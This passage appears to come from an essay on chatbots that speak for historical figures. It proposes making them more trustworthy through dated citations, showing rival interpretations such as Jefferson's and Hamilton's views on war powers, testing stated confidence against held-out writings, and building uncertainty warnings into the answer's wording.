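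FoundersChat and George AI both promise sources, but users also need to know whether the passages support the conclusion and whether the system shows the ones that don't. Even a genuine quotation can mislead. Inverse's *Darren Aronofsky’s AI American Revolution Is Even Worse Than It Looks* points out that in a 2026 AI series about the Revolution, Washington addresses his troops with words he actually wrote in a letter to John Hancock, the president of Congress. The words describe the difficulty of disbanding one army and recruiting another within musket shot of the enemy. In the letter, this reads as a report of how bad things were, but in a speech to soldiers it becomes a boast. A citation should therefore include the date and the recipient.

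Presenting rival readings would help most on questions that look settled. Thompson says the founders' papers are unambiguous on whether a president may wage war without consulting Congress. The papers are fairly clear about starting a war, but Jefferson and Hamilton disagreed about responding to an attack. When Tripoli attacked American ships in 1801, Jefferson said he couldn't go beyond defence without Congress, and Hamilton replied that no declaration was needed once an enemy had begun the war. A user who asks what "the founders" thought should see that disagreement.

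A stated confidence level is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Developers can't check a forecast of Orwell's opinion in 1983, but they could train a model on text written up to the end of 1943 and ask it about positions Orwell took in 1944 and 1945. If it gives 80% confidence on fifty such questions, it should be right on about forty. Passing this test would still be weak evidence of accuracy about the 1980s, since Orwell changed less in two years than he might have in thirty-three. Developers could run a similar test on living writers, who could also explain what the model got wrong.

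A chatbot could also rephrase a leading question before answering it, try the opposite wording, and tell the user if the answer changes. If the answer is likely to be published, the chatbot could answer the question twenty times and report how often it gave each answer.

Labels are weaker protection. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Rini and Cohen note that Trump's mouth was visibly out of sync with the rest of his face and that the last line identified the video as fake, but some commenters thought it was real. People also crop labels out of screenshots. A warning is more likely to stay with the answer if it is part of the wording, in the third person, as in "King would very probably have wanted this", because anyone who deletes "very probably" has to misquote the chatbot.
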